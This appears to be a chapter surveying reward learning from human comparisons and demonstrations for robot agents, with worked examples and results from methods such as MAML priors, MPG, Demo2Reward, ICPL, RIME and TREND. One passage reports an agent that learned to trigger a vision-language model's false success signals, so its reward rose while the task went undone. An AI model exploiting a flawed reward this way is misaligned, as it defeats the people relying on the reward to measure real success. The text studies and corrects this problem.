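In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) took their prior from ten earlier tasks for a simulated robot arm. The tasks came from Meta-World, a benchmark of tabletop jobs such as opening a door or pushing a block, and each had 25 versions with different object positions. For each version, they recorded scripted controllers with added noise and used the known reward to label 6,000 pairs of segments. This gave 1.5 million comparisons in total without any human labels.

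If the learner simply fitted one reward model to all these comparisons, the tasks would partly cancel out, because one rewards an open window and another a closed one. Hejna and Sadigh instead used model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for a good starting point. It chooses the network's weights ψ to minimise

Σᵢ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

where Dᵢ contains the comparisons from task i, L is the Bradley-Terry penalty and α is the size of an adjustment. The term ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ) is the network after one adjustment to task i. MAML therefore judges ψ by how well the network does after it has adapted to each task.

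On a new task, the agent trains with SAC, and a judge answers 8 to 20 questions every 5,000 steps. After each batch of answers, the learner resets its reward model to ψ and refits it to all the answers so far. Hejna and Sadigh also tried a version that started from ψ without resetting to it later. That version generally did better than PEBBLE, which uses no earlier data, but worse than the full method.

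They tested six new Meta-World tasks, with a computer judging the comparisons. The budgets were 200 comparisons for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. Each budget was a twentieth of the largest one used for that task in the original PEBBLE experiments. In every task except pressing a button, the agents eventually did as well as agents trained on the true reward. PEBBLE could not learn a useful policy with so few comparisons. Halving the budgets made little difference in three of the tasks.

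In another test, a two-legged robot had to run at 1.5 metres per second. The method needed only about 100 comparisons, while PEBBLE did much worse even with 1,000. But the ten earlier tasks were the same run at other speeds, from 0.25 to 2.75 metres per second, so the reward model had already been trained on both slower and faster runs.

The budgets for human judges were smaller still. One person, who knew both the method and the benchmarks, gave 36 answers for moving a point to a hidden goal, 48 for a simple two-jointed arm, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. The person trained four agents in parallel in sessions that lasted from 22 minutes to about an hour. The few-shot method learned to close the window, while PEBBLE failed completely.

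In these sessions, choosing questions by disagreement often produced two clips that looked identical to a person. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let the judge skip questions and drew half of the questions in the window and door tasks at random. The pretrained reward also made judging easier by leading the arm towards the objects early. The judge could then compare a closed window with an open one instead of two arm positions in empty space.

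The prior was less helpful for closing the door, where PEBBLE made some progress without it. An arm can close the door by slamming into it, but the pretrained reward encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh cite this as a case where pretraining restricts the reward model too much. They also expect starting from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

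On a real robot arm, the few-shot method came closer to every target than PEBBLE, but none of its average distances met the researchers' standard for success, which was 2.5 centimetres for reaching a point and 5 for pushing a block. They trained the agents in simulation, with 200 comparisons for reaching and 2,000 for pushing, then moved them to the robot. The arm stopped about 6 centimetres from its two targets on average, compared with 10 and 13 for PEBBLE. The block ended up 19 and 6 centimetres from its two targets, compared with 28 and 17.

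### Demonstrations of related tasks

Earlier tasks can also make up for a shortage of demonstrations. In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) gave the learner 2 to 25 demonstrations of a new task and 200 of each of several related tasks. The agent could practise only the new task. This restriction is realistic because a company may keep recordings of old jobs long after it has dismantled the equipment.

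MPG's reward is the sum of two rewards. The first comes from a classifier that takes a demonstration and a single state and action, and estimates the probability that an expert at the demonstrated task would act that way. The training label is yes if the state and action come from an expert at the same task, and no if they come from a different task or the action is the agent's own. Training on many tasks can teach the classifier which differences between situations matter. A classifier trained only on two demonstrations of opening a door might treat the position of the table as part of the task.

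The second reward guides the agent back when it strays. A network estimates p(s), the distance from state s to the nearest expert state. Liu and Zhang set p to zero at expert states and make it as large as possible everywhere else, on the condition that for every step the agent takes from sₜ to sₜ₊₁

p(sₜ) ≤ p(sₜ₊₁) + ζ

If the agent can get from a state to an expert state in five steps, p can be at most 5ζ there, so the shortest known way back sets the value. The full reward is

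d(s, a) + λ[p(sₜ) − p(sₜ₊₁)]

where d is the classifier's output, between 0 and 1. Liu and Zhang used λ = 100 and ζ = 0.001, so a step that brings the agent one step closer to expert behaviour earns 0.1.

The table compares MPG with the best of nine other methods on each task. The figures are success rates, averaged over five training runs.

| New task | Demonstrations of it | MPG | Best other method |
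|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 2 | 97% | 50% |
| Navigate a maze | 2 | 94% | 96% |
| Open a drawer | 5 | 94% | 66% |
| Unlock a door | 5 | 79% | 61% |
| Slide a plate back | 5 | 64% | 36% |
| Lock a door | 10 | 58% | 52% |
| Press a button behind a wall | 10 | 91% | 69% |
| Pull a lever | 25 | 93% | 52% |
| Stack a block | 25 | 62% | 26% |

MPG averaged 81.2%, 24.7 percentage points more than the best other method for each task. Some individual results are uncertain, such as locking a door, where the 95% confidence interval extends 32 points either side of MPG's average. Without the related demonstrations, MPG did about as well in most tasks as it did with the distance reward alone, so the classifier helped mainly because of the related tasks. A few related tasks may be enough, since block stacking improved when Liu and Zhang increased them from two to four, but not from four to eight.

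MPG reduces only the number of demonstrations needed for the new task. For the seven robot-arm tasks other than block stacking, the learner also had 2,000 demonstrations of ten other tasks, produced by scripted controllers that could already do them. The agents practised for 6 to 12 million steps. With at most 500 steps per attempt, that is at least 12,000 attempts, which would be hard to arrange on a physical robot. Liu and Zhang also note that a new agent cannot train from scratch on the finished reward, because the reward develops together with one particular agent. MPG is therefore better suited to producing one trained agent than a reusable reward model.

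### Rewards from pictures and descriptions

A new project with no earlier tasks can still use a vision-language model, trained on images and text from the internet. The designer describes the task, and the model classifies a video of each attempt as a success or a failure.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to fit a nut onto a peg, using only a vision-language model's judgments as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. The model often signalled success too early, for instance when the gripper had only picked up the nut, and the agent learned to trigger these false signals.

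Their remedy, Demo2Reward, uses a few demonstrations to improve the written instruction and leaves the model itself unchanged. A person marks the point in each demonstration where the task is complete. The learner cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive moments, so a single recording supplies many examples of failure and some of success. A second vision-language model sees examples of the first one's mistakes and proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it scores higher on

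share of failures correctly rejected + 0.01 × share of successes correctly accepted

The search lasts 100 rounds. In a task where the robot puts a can in its place, the original instruction accepted every success but also 26.1% of the failures. The final one accepted no failures and 68.8% of the successes, which raised the score from 0.749 to 1.007. An instruction that rejected everything would score almost as high, at 1.000, but the agent would learn nothing from it. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovers from such an instruction, so they ran it ten times and kept the best result.

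Each simulated task used three demonstrations. Agents trained with the improved instructions outperformed agents trained with the original ones by up to 40 percentage points, though they usually did worse than agents trained with the true reward. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, the improved instruction raised success by about 20 points after around 100 attempts and roughly matched a hand-made success test. The demonstrations also helped train the agents directly, so these results do not come from the reward alone.

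The error rates for the can task were measured on the same three demonstrations that the search used, so they may be higher on new videos. One instruction described a blue stick as red, apparently because the gripper made it look red to the model. The wrong color helped on the recordings but could fail under different lighting or from another camera angle, and Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting. The reward is also only yes or no, so it could not show that A is better than B for the delivery robot, where all four routes end in a successful delivery.

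### Asking people only about the doubtful pairs

A pretrained model can also answer the easy comparisons, leaving the difficult ones for a better judge. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ROVED. A small vision-language model turns an image and a description into two lists of numbers, and the similarity between the lists serves as a rough reward for the image. ROVED adds up these rewards along each of two segments and labels the segment with the higher total as better.

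These labels contain many mistakes, so ROVED checks each one against the reward model it is training. It keeps a label if the reward model gives it a reasonably high probability, and reverses it if that probability is below 1 in 1,000. It treats labels in between as doubtful and sends some of those pairs to the better judge, called the oracle, which can be a person or a large vision-language model. ROVED also needs 250 oracle answers at the start, before the reward model can check anything.

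The oracle's answers then improve the small model by training two extra layers on top of it. These layers also learn to predict which action led from one image to the next. This requires no labels and teaches them how the robot's movements change the scene. Without either the extra layers or the action prediction, the agent's success rate first rose and then fell.

Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight Meta-World tasks. In most of them, it matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle answers. It needed 63.5% fewer answers for pressing a button, 66.6% fewer for sweeping an object into a hole and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. The small model could not replace the oracle, since agents trained only on its similarity scores almost never succeeded.

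ROVED saved more oracle answers when its small model had already adapted to a similar task. A model adapted to door opening helped teach drawer opening, and one adapted to window closing helped teach window opening. In these tests, ROVED matched PEBBLE with 75% to 90% fewer oracle answers. The largest saving reduced 25,000 answers to 2,500, which is still far more than a small project could collect from people.

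When the oracle was a large model (Gemini 1.5 Pro), ROVED halved the number of questions without reducing performance. The large model took about 5 seconds per question, while the small one took less than a hundredth of a second, so asking the large model less often saved computing time and fees. The next section covers whether machine-made labels are accurate enough to use without a person.

### Letting a language model write the reward

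A language model can also write the reward function itself, as a short computer program. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) combines this with human comparisons. The language model receives a description of the task and some of the simulator's code, and writes six reward functions. *ICPL* trains one agent on each and makes a video of the result. A person picks the best and worst videos. The language model then receives the programs behind those two videos, a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and the differences between the winning programs from earlier rounds. It uses these to write six new programs.

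In each round, picking the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and picking the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds take 45 comparisons, and choosing among the five winners takes another four, for a total of 49. Training the 30 agents took less than a day on one graphics processor.

The prior here is the language model's knowledge of how people usually write rewards. A program with a handful of terms, such as forward speed, upright posture and smooth movement, has far fewer unknowns than a neural network. In the delivery example, a language model would probably propose a penalty for each step and, if the description mentioned mud, a penalty for each muddy square. The comparisons would then be needed only to correct the sizes of these penalties.

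Yu and colleagues measured how much the language model contributed before any feedback. They had it write 30 reward functions with no comparisons and kept the best one. The table shows scores on five simulated tasks, where higher is better.

| Task | PEBBLE, 15,000 comparisons | Language model, no comparisons | ICPL, simulated judge | ICPL, human judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying a quadcopter | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
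| Running on four legs | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Running on two legs | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Turning an object, first robot hand | 0.25 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Turning an object, second robot hand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Yu and colleagues say ICPL reduces human effort at least thirtyfold. But the language model's first attempts, made without any comparisons, already beat PEBBLE in all five tasks, and they accounted for most of ICPL's lead over PEBBLE in the two hand tasks.

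Yu and colleagues report that human comparisons improved scores by an average of 18.4% over the language model alone. Most of that comes from the quadcopter task, whose score is so close to zero that a small change makes a large percentage. The other four tasks improved by 8.7% on average, and two of them by only about 1%. The human trials also used a newer language model (GPT-4o) than the simulated ones (GPT-4). The scores without comparisons appear to come from GPT-4, so the newer model may account for some of the improvement. Each score is also the best of five experiments, chosen by the true reward.

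Comparisons are probably more valuable when the goal is hard to put into words. In another task, a simulated human figure had to jump like a person. With the early programs, the figure often lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. After several rounds of comparisons, it bent and used both legs. A clear majority of twenty volunteers preferred ICPL's jump to the one from the language model alone.

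The method also relies on the simulator, because the program can reward only quantities that the code can measure. For example, a delivery robot without a mud sensor could not use a mud penalty, however well the language model wrote it.

### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

If a project has no earlier tasks and no suitable pretrained model, it can still make its own prior from a few demonstrations. This is the idea behind DemPref, an algorithm related to the work in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. The learner first uses the demonstrations to work out how plausible each reward is, and then asks for comparisons to narrow the possibilities further. In symbols, the plausibility of w is proportional to

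starting plausibility of w × probability of the demonstrations given w × probability of the answers given w

Suppose the designer assigns probability 1/2 to w = 1, which makes B the best route, and 1/2 to w = 3, which makes A the best. The operator and the judge both have β = 1. The table shows how strongly one piece of evidence supports each value.

| Evidence | Which value it supports |
|---|---|
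| A recording of A | w = 3, by 3.3 to 1 |
| The judge prefers A to B | w = 3, by 2.7 to 1 |
| The judge prefers C to D | w = 3, by 15 to 1 |
| A recording of B | w = 1, by 2.2 to 1 |

One recording of A raises the probability of w = 3 from 50% to 77%, and an answer in favour of C over D then raises it to 98%. If w is 3, a recording from this operator supplies on average about 1.4 times as much evidence as an answer about A and B, but about 0.4 times as much as an answer about C and D. Whether to collect a demonstration therefore depends on how informative the available questions are and how long demonstrations and answers take. In the book-summary project, a demonstration took about 1.6 times as long as a comparison.

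Demonstrations can also spare the judge from watching clumsy clips of an untrained agent. For Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues (2018) first trained the agent to copy demonstrations and then improved it with comparisons, so the judge could start with competent play. Their method puts a prior on the agent's behaviour as well as on its reward, but it still took considerable human effort, as the comparison with T-REX showed.

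In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) use one demonstration to learn more from each comparison. When a judge prefers one segment to another, the label doesn't show which steps led to that preference. The Bradley-Terry penalty depends only on the segments' total rewards, so a network can lower it by giving every step of the preferred segment a slightly higher reward. Gao and colleagues found that standard training produced almost constant rewards within each segment.

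Their method, search-based preference weighting (SPW), finds the closest match in the demonstration for each step of a labelled segment. If dₜ is the distance from step t to its match, the step gets the weight

wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / Σ exp(−dₜ′/τ)

where the sum runs over the whole segment and τ controls how much the weights differ. The learner then fits the Bradley-Terry model to the weighted sum of the rewards. Steps that resemble the expert's count for more, but the judge's answers still determine whether their reward is high or low.

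Gao and colleagues tested SPW on eight Meta-World tasks, using stored recordings, one expert demonstration and 100 or 200 simulated labels. They also adapted three older ways to combine the two kinds of data. The table gives the average success rates with 100 labels.

| Use of the demonstration | Success |
|---|---|
| None, labels only | 45% |
| Copy it first, then train on the labels (after Ibarz and colleagues) | 42% |
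| Fit the reward model to it first, then to the labels | 22% |
| Add artificial comparisons, as in D-REX | 50% |
| SPW | 62% |

With one demonstration and 200 labels, SPW reached 69%, while the best of the five methods without a demonstration reached 56%. Even with only 100 labels, SPW did better than any of those five did with 200. The demonstration alone was not enough. Copying it without any labels worked in 72% of attempts to open a drawer, but in only 7% of attempts to sweep an object into a hole.

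Gao and colleagues also collected 200 labels from experienced human judges for each of two tasks. In closing a box, SPW succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 19% for the better of the two other methods. In sweeping an object into a hole, it succeeded in 70%, compared with 40% for the better of the other two.

The poor results in the second and third rows are only weak evidence against the older approaches. A main reason to copy demonstrations first is that an agent that starts out better can give the judge better clips to compare, but here the pairs came from a fixed set of recordings, so this could not happen. In the third row, the learner trained a single network on the demonstration and then adjusted it, whereas a Bayesian method would track every plausible reward. That row is still a warning, because careless use of even an expert demonstration halved the success rate.

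SPW gives little weight to steps that are unlike anything in the demonstration, even though such a step may be a serious mistake. Its weights also add up to 1 for every segment, which removes the effect of length. On the delivery routes, a clean route would always total −1, and a muddy one −1 minus some share of w. The judge's preference for B over C would then imply that mud is an advantage, and the preference for C over D would imply the opposite. SPW therefore suits segments of equal length, which Gao and colleagues used.

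### When a poor demonstration makes things worse

Random errors cancel over many recordings, but a few recordings can still mislead. Three recordings of B favour w = 1 over w = 3 by 11 to 1. If the judge then prefers C to D, the probability of w = 3 is only 58%. Without the recordings, the same answer would have raised it to 94%.

Systematic errors do more harm as recordings accumulate. Ten typical recordings from the operator who drives as if w were 1.5 favour w = 1 by about 35 to 1, and a single correct answer about C and D cannot outweigh them. The designer would have spent time on demonstrations and would then need extra comparisons to undo their effect.

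One protection is to assume a lower β for the demonstrations than for the comparisons. If the learner assumes β = 0.2 for the operator, three recordings of B followed by an answer in favour of C give w = 3 a probability of 92% instead of 58%. But good demonstrations then count for less too. A single recording of A raises the probability of w = 3 to 57% instead of 77%.

The learner can also ask the judge to compare the demonstration with other attempts, and treat it as good only if the judge prefers it. This uses a few answers from the budget, but nobody has to guess the operator's skill. If the operator can only drive B, the designer would do better to record C and D as well and ask for a ranking than to record B again, since that ranking was enough to find route A.

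## How many wrong labels can a small data set stand?

The delivery robot could work out that route A was best from a correct ranking of B, C and D. This inference depended on the comparison of C with D, which a judge with β = 1 gets right only 73% of the time. A wrong answer implies that w, the penalty for a muddy square, is below 2.5, when its true value is 3. The estimate of w then falls from 3.65 to 1.35, and the robot takes route B.

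One remedy is to ask several judges and keep the majority's answer. A majority of three is right 82% of the time and a majority of five 88%, but it takes 11 judges to reach 95%. In this case it is better to keep every judge's answer and fit w to all of them. If two of three judges pick C, the estimate from this pair alone is 2.85. If two of three pick D, it is 2.15, which is still high enough for the robot to drive A, because a split vote is evidence that the routes are close. The robot goes wrong only if all three judges pick D, which happens 2% of the time, whereas the majority is wrong 18% of the time.

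This advantage depends on why judges err. Suppose one of three judges presses the wrong button while comparing A with D, an easy pair. The learner would treat the split as a sign that A and D are close, estimate w at 1.35 and send the robot along B. A majority vote would remove that mistake.

### What random errors cost

A correct answer to a yes-or-no question supplies at most one bit of information. If judges give the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the pair, a label supplies at most

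1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

The last column of the table applies this to the 12 recordings that T-REX learned from, which take about 29 bits to put in order.

| Wrong answers | Most bits per label | Fewest labels per bit | Fewest labels to order 12 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 29 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 | 55 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 | 104 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 | 243 |
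| 40% | 0.03 | 34 | 993 |

At a 20% error rate, one answer for each of the 66 pairs supplies at most 18 bits in total, so no method could reliably recover the full order from those answers. A learner often doesn't need the full order, but real methods extract less information from each label than the maximum.

Reducing the error rate from 30% to 20% helps more than doubling the number of labels. A project with careless judges may therefore gain more from clearer instructions or better video than from more labels.

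### Ask again or ask about a new pair?

Suppose judges make random errors 20% of the time, and both possible labels for a pair seem equally likely beforehand. The first judge's label supplies 0.28 bits, and a second judge's label for the same pair adds 0.18. A third adds 0.28 if the first two disagreed but only 0.07 if they agreed. The first label for a new, equally informative pair also supplies 0.28 bits. It is therefore usually better to label a new pair than to relabel an old one, and a third label is worth collecting only to settle a disagreement.

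But pairs are not always equally informative. An answer about C and D gives about eight times as much information about w as an answer about B and C, so asking about C and D again would be better than moving on.

Repeated questions can also be used to estimate the error rate. If two judges err independently with probability e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites a disagreement rate of about 25% among human labellers, which would mean that each errs about 15% of the time. Fifty repeated pairs would narrow the estimated error rate to roughly 11% to 19%. But this calculation misses mistakes that both judges make, because they agree in those cases.

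### How often are labels wrong?

Rajaram and colleagues also cite 5% to 38% as a realistic range for error rates. Several experiments with robots and games had error rates of 38% or higher.

Brown and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare the recordings from their T-REX experiments on Atari games. Six workers judged each pair and could answer "not sure", and the most common answer became the label. Dropping ties and pairs where "not sure" won left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs in each game. T-REX then learned from these labels instead of the correct ranking.

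| Game | Correct labels | Best demonstration | T-REX, correct ranking | T-REX, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 88% | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 59% | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 78% | 13,235 | 0 | 3 |
| Pong | 80% | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Qbert | 76% | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 80% | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 85% | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

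The paper's text gives an accuracy range of 63% to 88%, but its result for Enduro is lower. T-REX beat the best demonstration in five games with crowd labels and in seven with the correct ranking.

T-REX's success in Beam Rider and Qbert is weak evidence that it tolerates bad labels, because the D-REX experiments showed that an agent rewarded only for staying alive also scores well in those games. Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders are better evidence, because such an agent scored much lower than T-REX in them. In those three games, 80% to 88% of the labels were correct.

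Six votes removed surprisingly few errors. If the workers had erred independently, a majority that was right 63% of the time would mean each worker was right only about 55% of the time. Brown and colleagues suspect that some workers clicked at random to finish quickly. Others may have misunderstood the game in the same way, which more votes would not correct.

Non-experts who try harder can also disagree with an expert's standard. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to compare clips of a one-legged robot, telling them only that it should learn to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task. With the RIME method, described below, the robot still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 answers.

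If those errors had been spread randomly across the pairs, 100 answers would have supplied at most 3 bits. But the error rate may have varied widely between pairs. If the students guessed on 80 pairs of nearly identical clips and were always right on the other 20, the overall error rate would also be 40%, but their answers would supply up to 20 bits.

Vision-language models can be just as unreliable. In *TREND*, Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, compare pairs of images of a simulated robot arm. It mislabeled 36.4% of the pairs when the task was to open a drawer. For hammering a nail and pressing a button, the error rate reached 50%, the same as guessing. Newer models may do better, but these rates are a reason to check a sample of machine-made labels by hand before relying on them alone.

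### Error or a different goal?

All of these rates count an answer as wrong if it contradicts a score or reward function that someone wrote in advance. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to two sets of human labels from Adroit, a benchmark in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. They found that 60% of the labels in one set and 55% in the other contradicted the benchmark's reward. They treat this disagreement as noise and conclude that it was the main limit on their method's performance.

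Random errors cannot fully explain these figures, because even pure guessing would contradict the reward only half the time on average. If there were few labels, chance might explain the excess over half. With 100 labels, guessing would produce at least 55 contradictions about 18% of the time and at least 60 about 3% of the time.

The judges may also have applied a different standard from the benchmark, which adds up the reward within a clip. Knox and colleagues found that people also consider where the behaviour is heading. A judge might prefer a clip in which the hand has nearly regained its grip to one in which it is about to drop the pen. That choice could contradict the benchmark and still be right about the task.

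A designer can investigate this without knowing the true reward by giving the same pairs to two judges. If both make random errors 40% of the time, they will agree on only 52% of the pairs. If they agree much more often than that but still contradict the written reward, they probably share either a standard that the written reward leaves out or a misconception. Asking the judges for their reasons could help distinguish the two. If they share a standard, the designer should change the written reward instead of correcting the labels.

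Judges can also want the right thing and fail to see it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are hard because the two items are close from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are

default + attention × true difference

where the default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. Suppose the video barely shows the mud, and judges split evenly between C and D. A Bradley-Terry learner would conclude that the two routes are equally good and that w is 2.5, whatever its true value. More answers from the same video would only make the learner more confident. Finding out which item is better takes a number of labels proportional to 1 / (attention × difference)², so halving the judges' attention quadruples the number of labels.

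Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most judges are right about every pair. Suppose judges compare B and C carefully, with β = 1, but pay little attention to pairs that include A, with β = 0.1. They prefer B to C 88% of the time, A to C 57% and A to B 52%. If the designer gives each route its own score and fits the scores to equal numbers of answers about each pair, B comes out above A because B wins more comparisons in total. Xing constructs a similar case.

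Xing also examined human votes between language models on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site. Circular preferences, in which one model beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first, were more common than expected by chance. This could be because voters paid uneven attention or because they wanted different things. In a separate data set of visual comparisons, response times gave information about the size of the difference that the answers did not. A project could record response times with almost no extra effort.

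### Errors in simulation

Most tests of robustness use simulated judges. Many of these judges come from B-Pref, a benchmark that Lee, Smith and colleagues published in 2021. Cheng and colleagues describe five of them, all of which base their labels on the true reward. Oracle always picks the segment with the higher total reward. Skip gives no label when the totals are low, Equal labels the pair a tie when they are close, and Myopic gives more weight to the end of a segment. Mistake reverses the correct label with a fixed probability.

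Mistake lowers performance the most. In a simulated walking task, PEBBLE's return was 877 with Oracle, 904 with Skip, 931 with Equal and 763 with Myopic. With Mistake, it was 749 when 10% of answers were wrong and 431 when 30% were wrong, even though the learner had twice as many labels in the 30% case.

The Mistake judge errs as often on an obvious pair as on a close one, and its errors are independent. All five judges base their labels on the benchmark's reward, though Myopic gives more weight to recent events. They therefore cannot represent crowd workers who share a misconception, or the judges in the Adroit data if those judges used a standard of their own. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between B-Pref's errors and those of real people needs more study.

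Brown and colleagues simulated ranking errors by repeatedly swapping random neighbours in a correct ranking of the nine worst Hopper recordings, then counting how many of the 36 pairs ended up in the wrong order. T-REX's performance, averaged over nine runs at each noise level, declined gradually as the noise increased. The method tolerated up to about 15% wrong pairs, or roughly five of the 36.

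This result covers one task with a favourable kind of error. A few swaps between neighbours in the ranking mostly involve recordings of similar quality, while a real judge may also misplace a very good or very bad one. Even a swap between neighbours can matter when the ranking is short, as when exchanging C and D sent the delivery robot along B.

### Filtering and flipping suspect labels

The simplest fix is to assume some random errors when fitting the reward, as Christiano and colleagues did. In the delivery example with one wrong answer in three, the data favour the wrong value, w = 1.35, over w = 3.65 by 10 to 1. If the learner assumes that 20% of answers are reversed at random, the ratio falls to 3 to 1, so it still prefers the wrong value but with less confidence.

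RIME, which builds on PEBBLE, is designed to identify the wrong labels. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so a wrong label should have a large penalty early in training, meaning that the reward model gives that label a low probability.

Cheng and colleagues base their threshold for a suspicious penalty on ρ, the largest penalty on any label that the learner trusted in the last update. A correct label then has probability at least exp(−ρ), so the opposite answer has probability at most 1 − exp(−ρ), and its penalty is at least about −ln ρ + ρ/2. For example, if ρ is 0.31, a wrong label should have a penalty of at least 1.3.

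At each update, RIME sorts the labels by their penalties:

1. It keeps a label if the penalty is below −ln ρ + ρ/2 + ks, where s is the standard deviation of the penalties. The multiplier k falls from 3 to 1 during training. This extra margin protects correct labels about new behaviour, which the reward model has not yet learned to score.
2. It reverses a label if the penalty is above 6.9, which means that the model gives that answer a probability below 1 in 1,000.
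3. It leaves the remaining labels out of this update and checks them again at the next one.

RIME also gives the reward model a warm start. While the agent explores, and before the reward model receives any human labels, the model learns to predict the exploration bonus that PEBBLE gives for reaching unfamiliar states. Training on human labels then starts from this model instead of from random weights. The agent also keeps the value estimates it learned during exploration, which PEBBLE discards.

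The table shows RIME's results in three simulated tasks, averaged over five runs. N is 500 labels for the two-legged Walker, 2,000 for a four-legged robot and 10,000 for pressing a button.

| Labels | Wrong | Most bits in total | Walker, return | Four-legged robot, return | Button, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2N | 20% | 0.56N | 894 | 477 | 93% |
| N | 10% | 0.53N | 909 | 484 | 100% |
| N | 20% | 0.28N | 806 | 400 | 92% |
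| 2N | 30% | 0.24N | 741 | 301 | 80% |
| N | 30% | 0.12N | 493 | 117 | 39% |

Performance follows the number of bits much more closely than the number of labels. Doubling the labels made up for an increase in errors from 10% to 20%, but at 30% it was not enough. Results varied a lot between runs, so the small differences between the first two rows may be due to chance.

RIME still performed much better than PEBBLE when labels were wrong. With 30% of answers wrong and 2N labels, PEBBLE scored 431 on Walker and 125 on the four-legged robot task, and succeeded in 22% of attempts at the button-pressing task. A simpler filter, which drops the labels with the largest penalties, up to 30% of all labels, came close to RIME in two of four tasks. The 30% limit happened to match the true error rate, which a real project would not know.

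### Why filtering is hardest with few labels

A filter needs enough correct labels to produce a reward model that disagrees with the wrong ones. After the judge mistakenly prefers D to C, the learner has three labels and estimates w at 1.35. At that value, the wrong label has a penalty of only 0.10, while the correct label B over D has the largest penalty, 0.23. A filter that dropped the label with the largest penalty would therefore discard a correct one, and the estimate of w would then fall indefinitely.

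Suppose two more judges compare C with D, and both pick C. The estimate rises to 2.83. The penalty on the wrong label rises to 1.08, compared with 0.42 for each of the two correct labels on the same pair. The filter could now find the mistake, but only because more judges compared that pair.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar problem when they removed RIME's warm start. On Walker, with 500 labels and 10% of them wrong, filtering and flipping labels alone gave a return of 688, compared with 749 for PEBBLE without any repair. That difference may be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. Adding the warm start raised the return to 909. On a button-pressing task, with 20,000 labels and 30% of them wrong, filtering and flipping raised success from 22% to 65% even without the warm start.

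Rajaram and colleagues' method, SARA, doesn't need to judge individual labels. It puts all the preferred segments in one group and all the rejected ones in another, ignoring which segments were compared with each other. It then learns a summary of each group and rewards behaviour that resembles the preferred group. They report stable performance with up to 20% of the labels wrong, but all the methods they tested deteriorated at 40%. Each summary depends on many segments, so a single wrong label should have less influence. With only three comparisons, though, each summary would average over very few segments.

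### Letting three models check one another

A reward model that selects its own training labels can reinforce its mistakes. TREND therefore trains three models from different random starting weights, with the labels in a different order for each. For each batch, every model selects the 60% of labels with the smallest penalties. The first model passes its selection to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, and each trains only on the labels it receives.

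Huang and colleagues combine this with one to three expert demonstrations. The agent first learns to copy the demonstrations, instead of exploring as in PEBBLE, and keeps copying them later while it learns from the reward model. Copying improves the clips that judges compare and limits how much a bad reward can worsen the agent's behaviour.

With 40% of simulated answers wrong, TREND succeeded in more than 80% of attempts in all three tasks. In the button-pressing task, PEBBLE failed completely. Cross-checking raised success to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. In the hammering task, the labels that TREND selected were about 80% correct, up from 60%. A version in which each model selected its own labels did worse than TREND but better than PEBBLE.

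TREND also worked well with Gemini's labels for opening a drawer, succeeding in about 90% of attempts, compared with 20% for an existing method that used the labels unchanged. Both methods performed poorly with the nearly random labels for hammering and pressing a button.

Ideally, the share of labels kept should match the share that are correct. Huang and colleagues saw performance fall when they kept too many or too few. A project could estimate the share of correct labels from repeated questions, but the expert demonstrations may be harder to obtain.

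### Calibrating on a few clean labels

*CleanRM*, which learns from yes-or-no verdicts on single answers, corrects for errors instead of removing labels. Its few clean verdicts can come from experts or from repeated labelling. A small network predicts two error rates for each answer: μ, the chance that a judge marks a good answer as bad, and ν, the chance that a judge marks a bad answer as good. If r is the recorded verdict, with 1 for good and 0 for bad, the corrected verdict is

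(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

To train this network, *CleanRM* matches the corrected verdicts with the clean ones so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. A match adds more to the total if the verdicts differ or the answers have different meanings, so the method compares each noisy verdict mainly with clean verdicts on similar answers. It then adjusts the predicted error rates to reduce the total.

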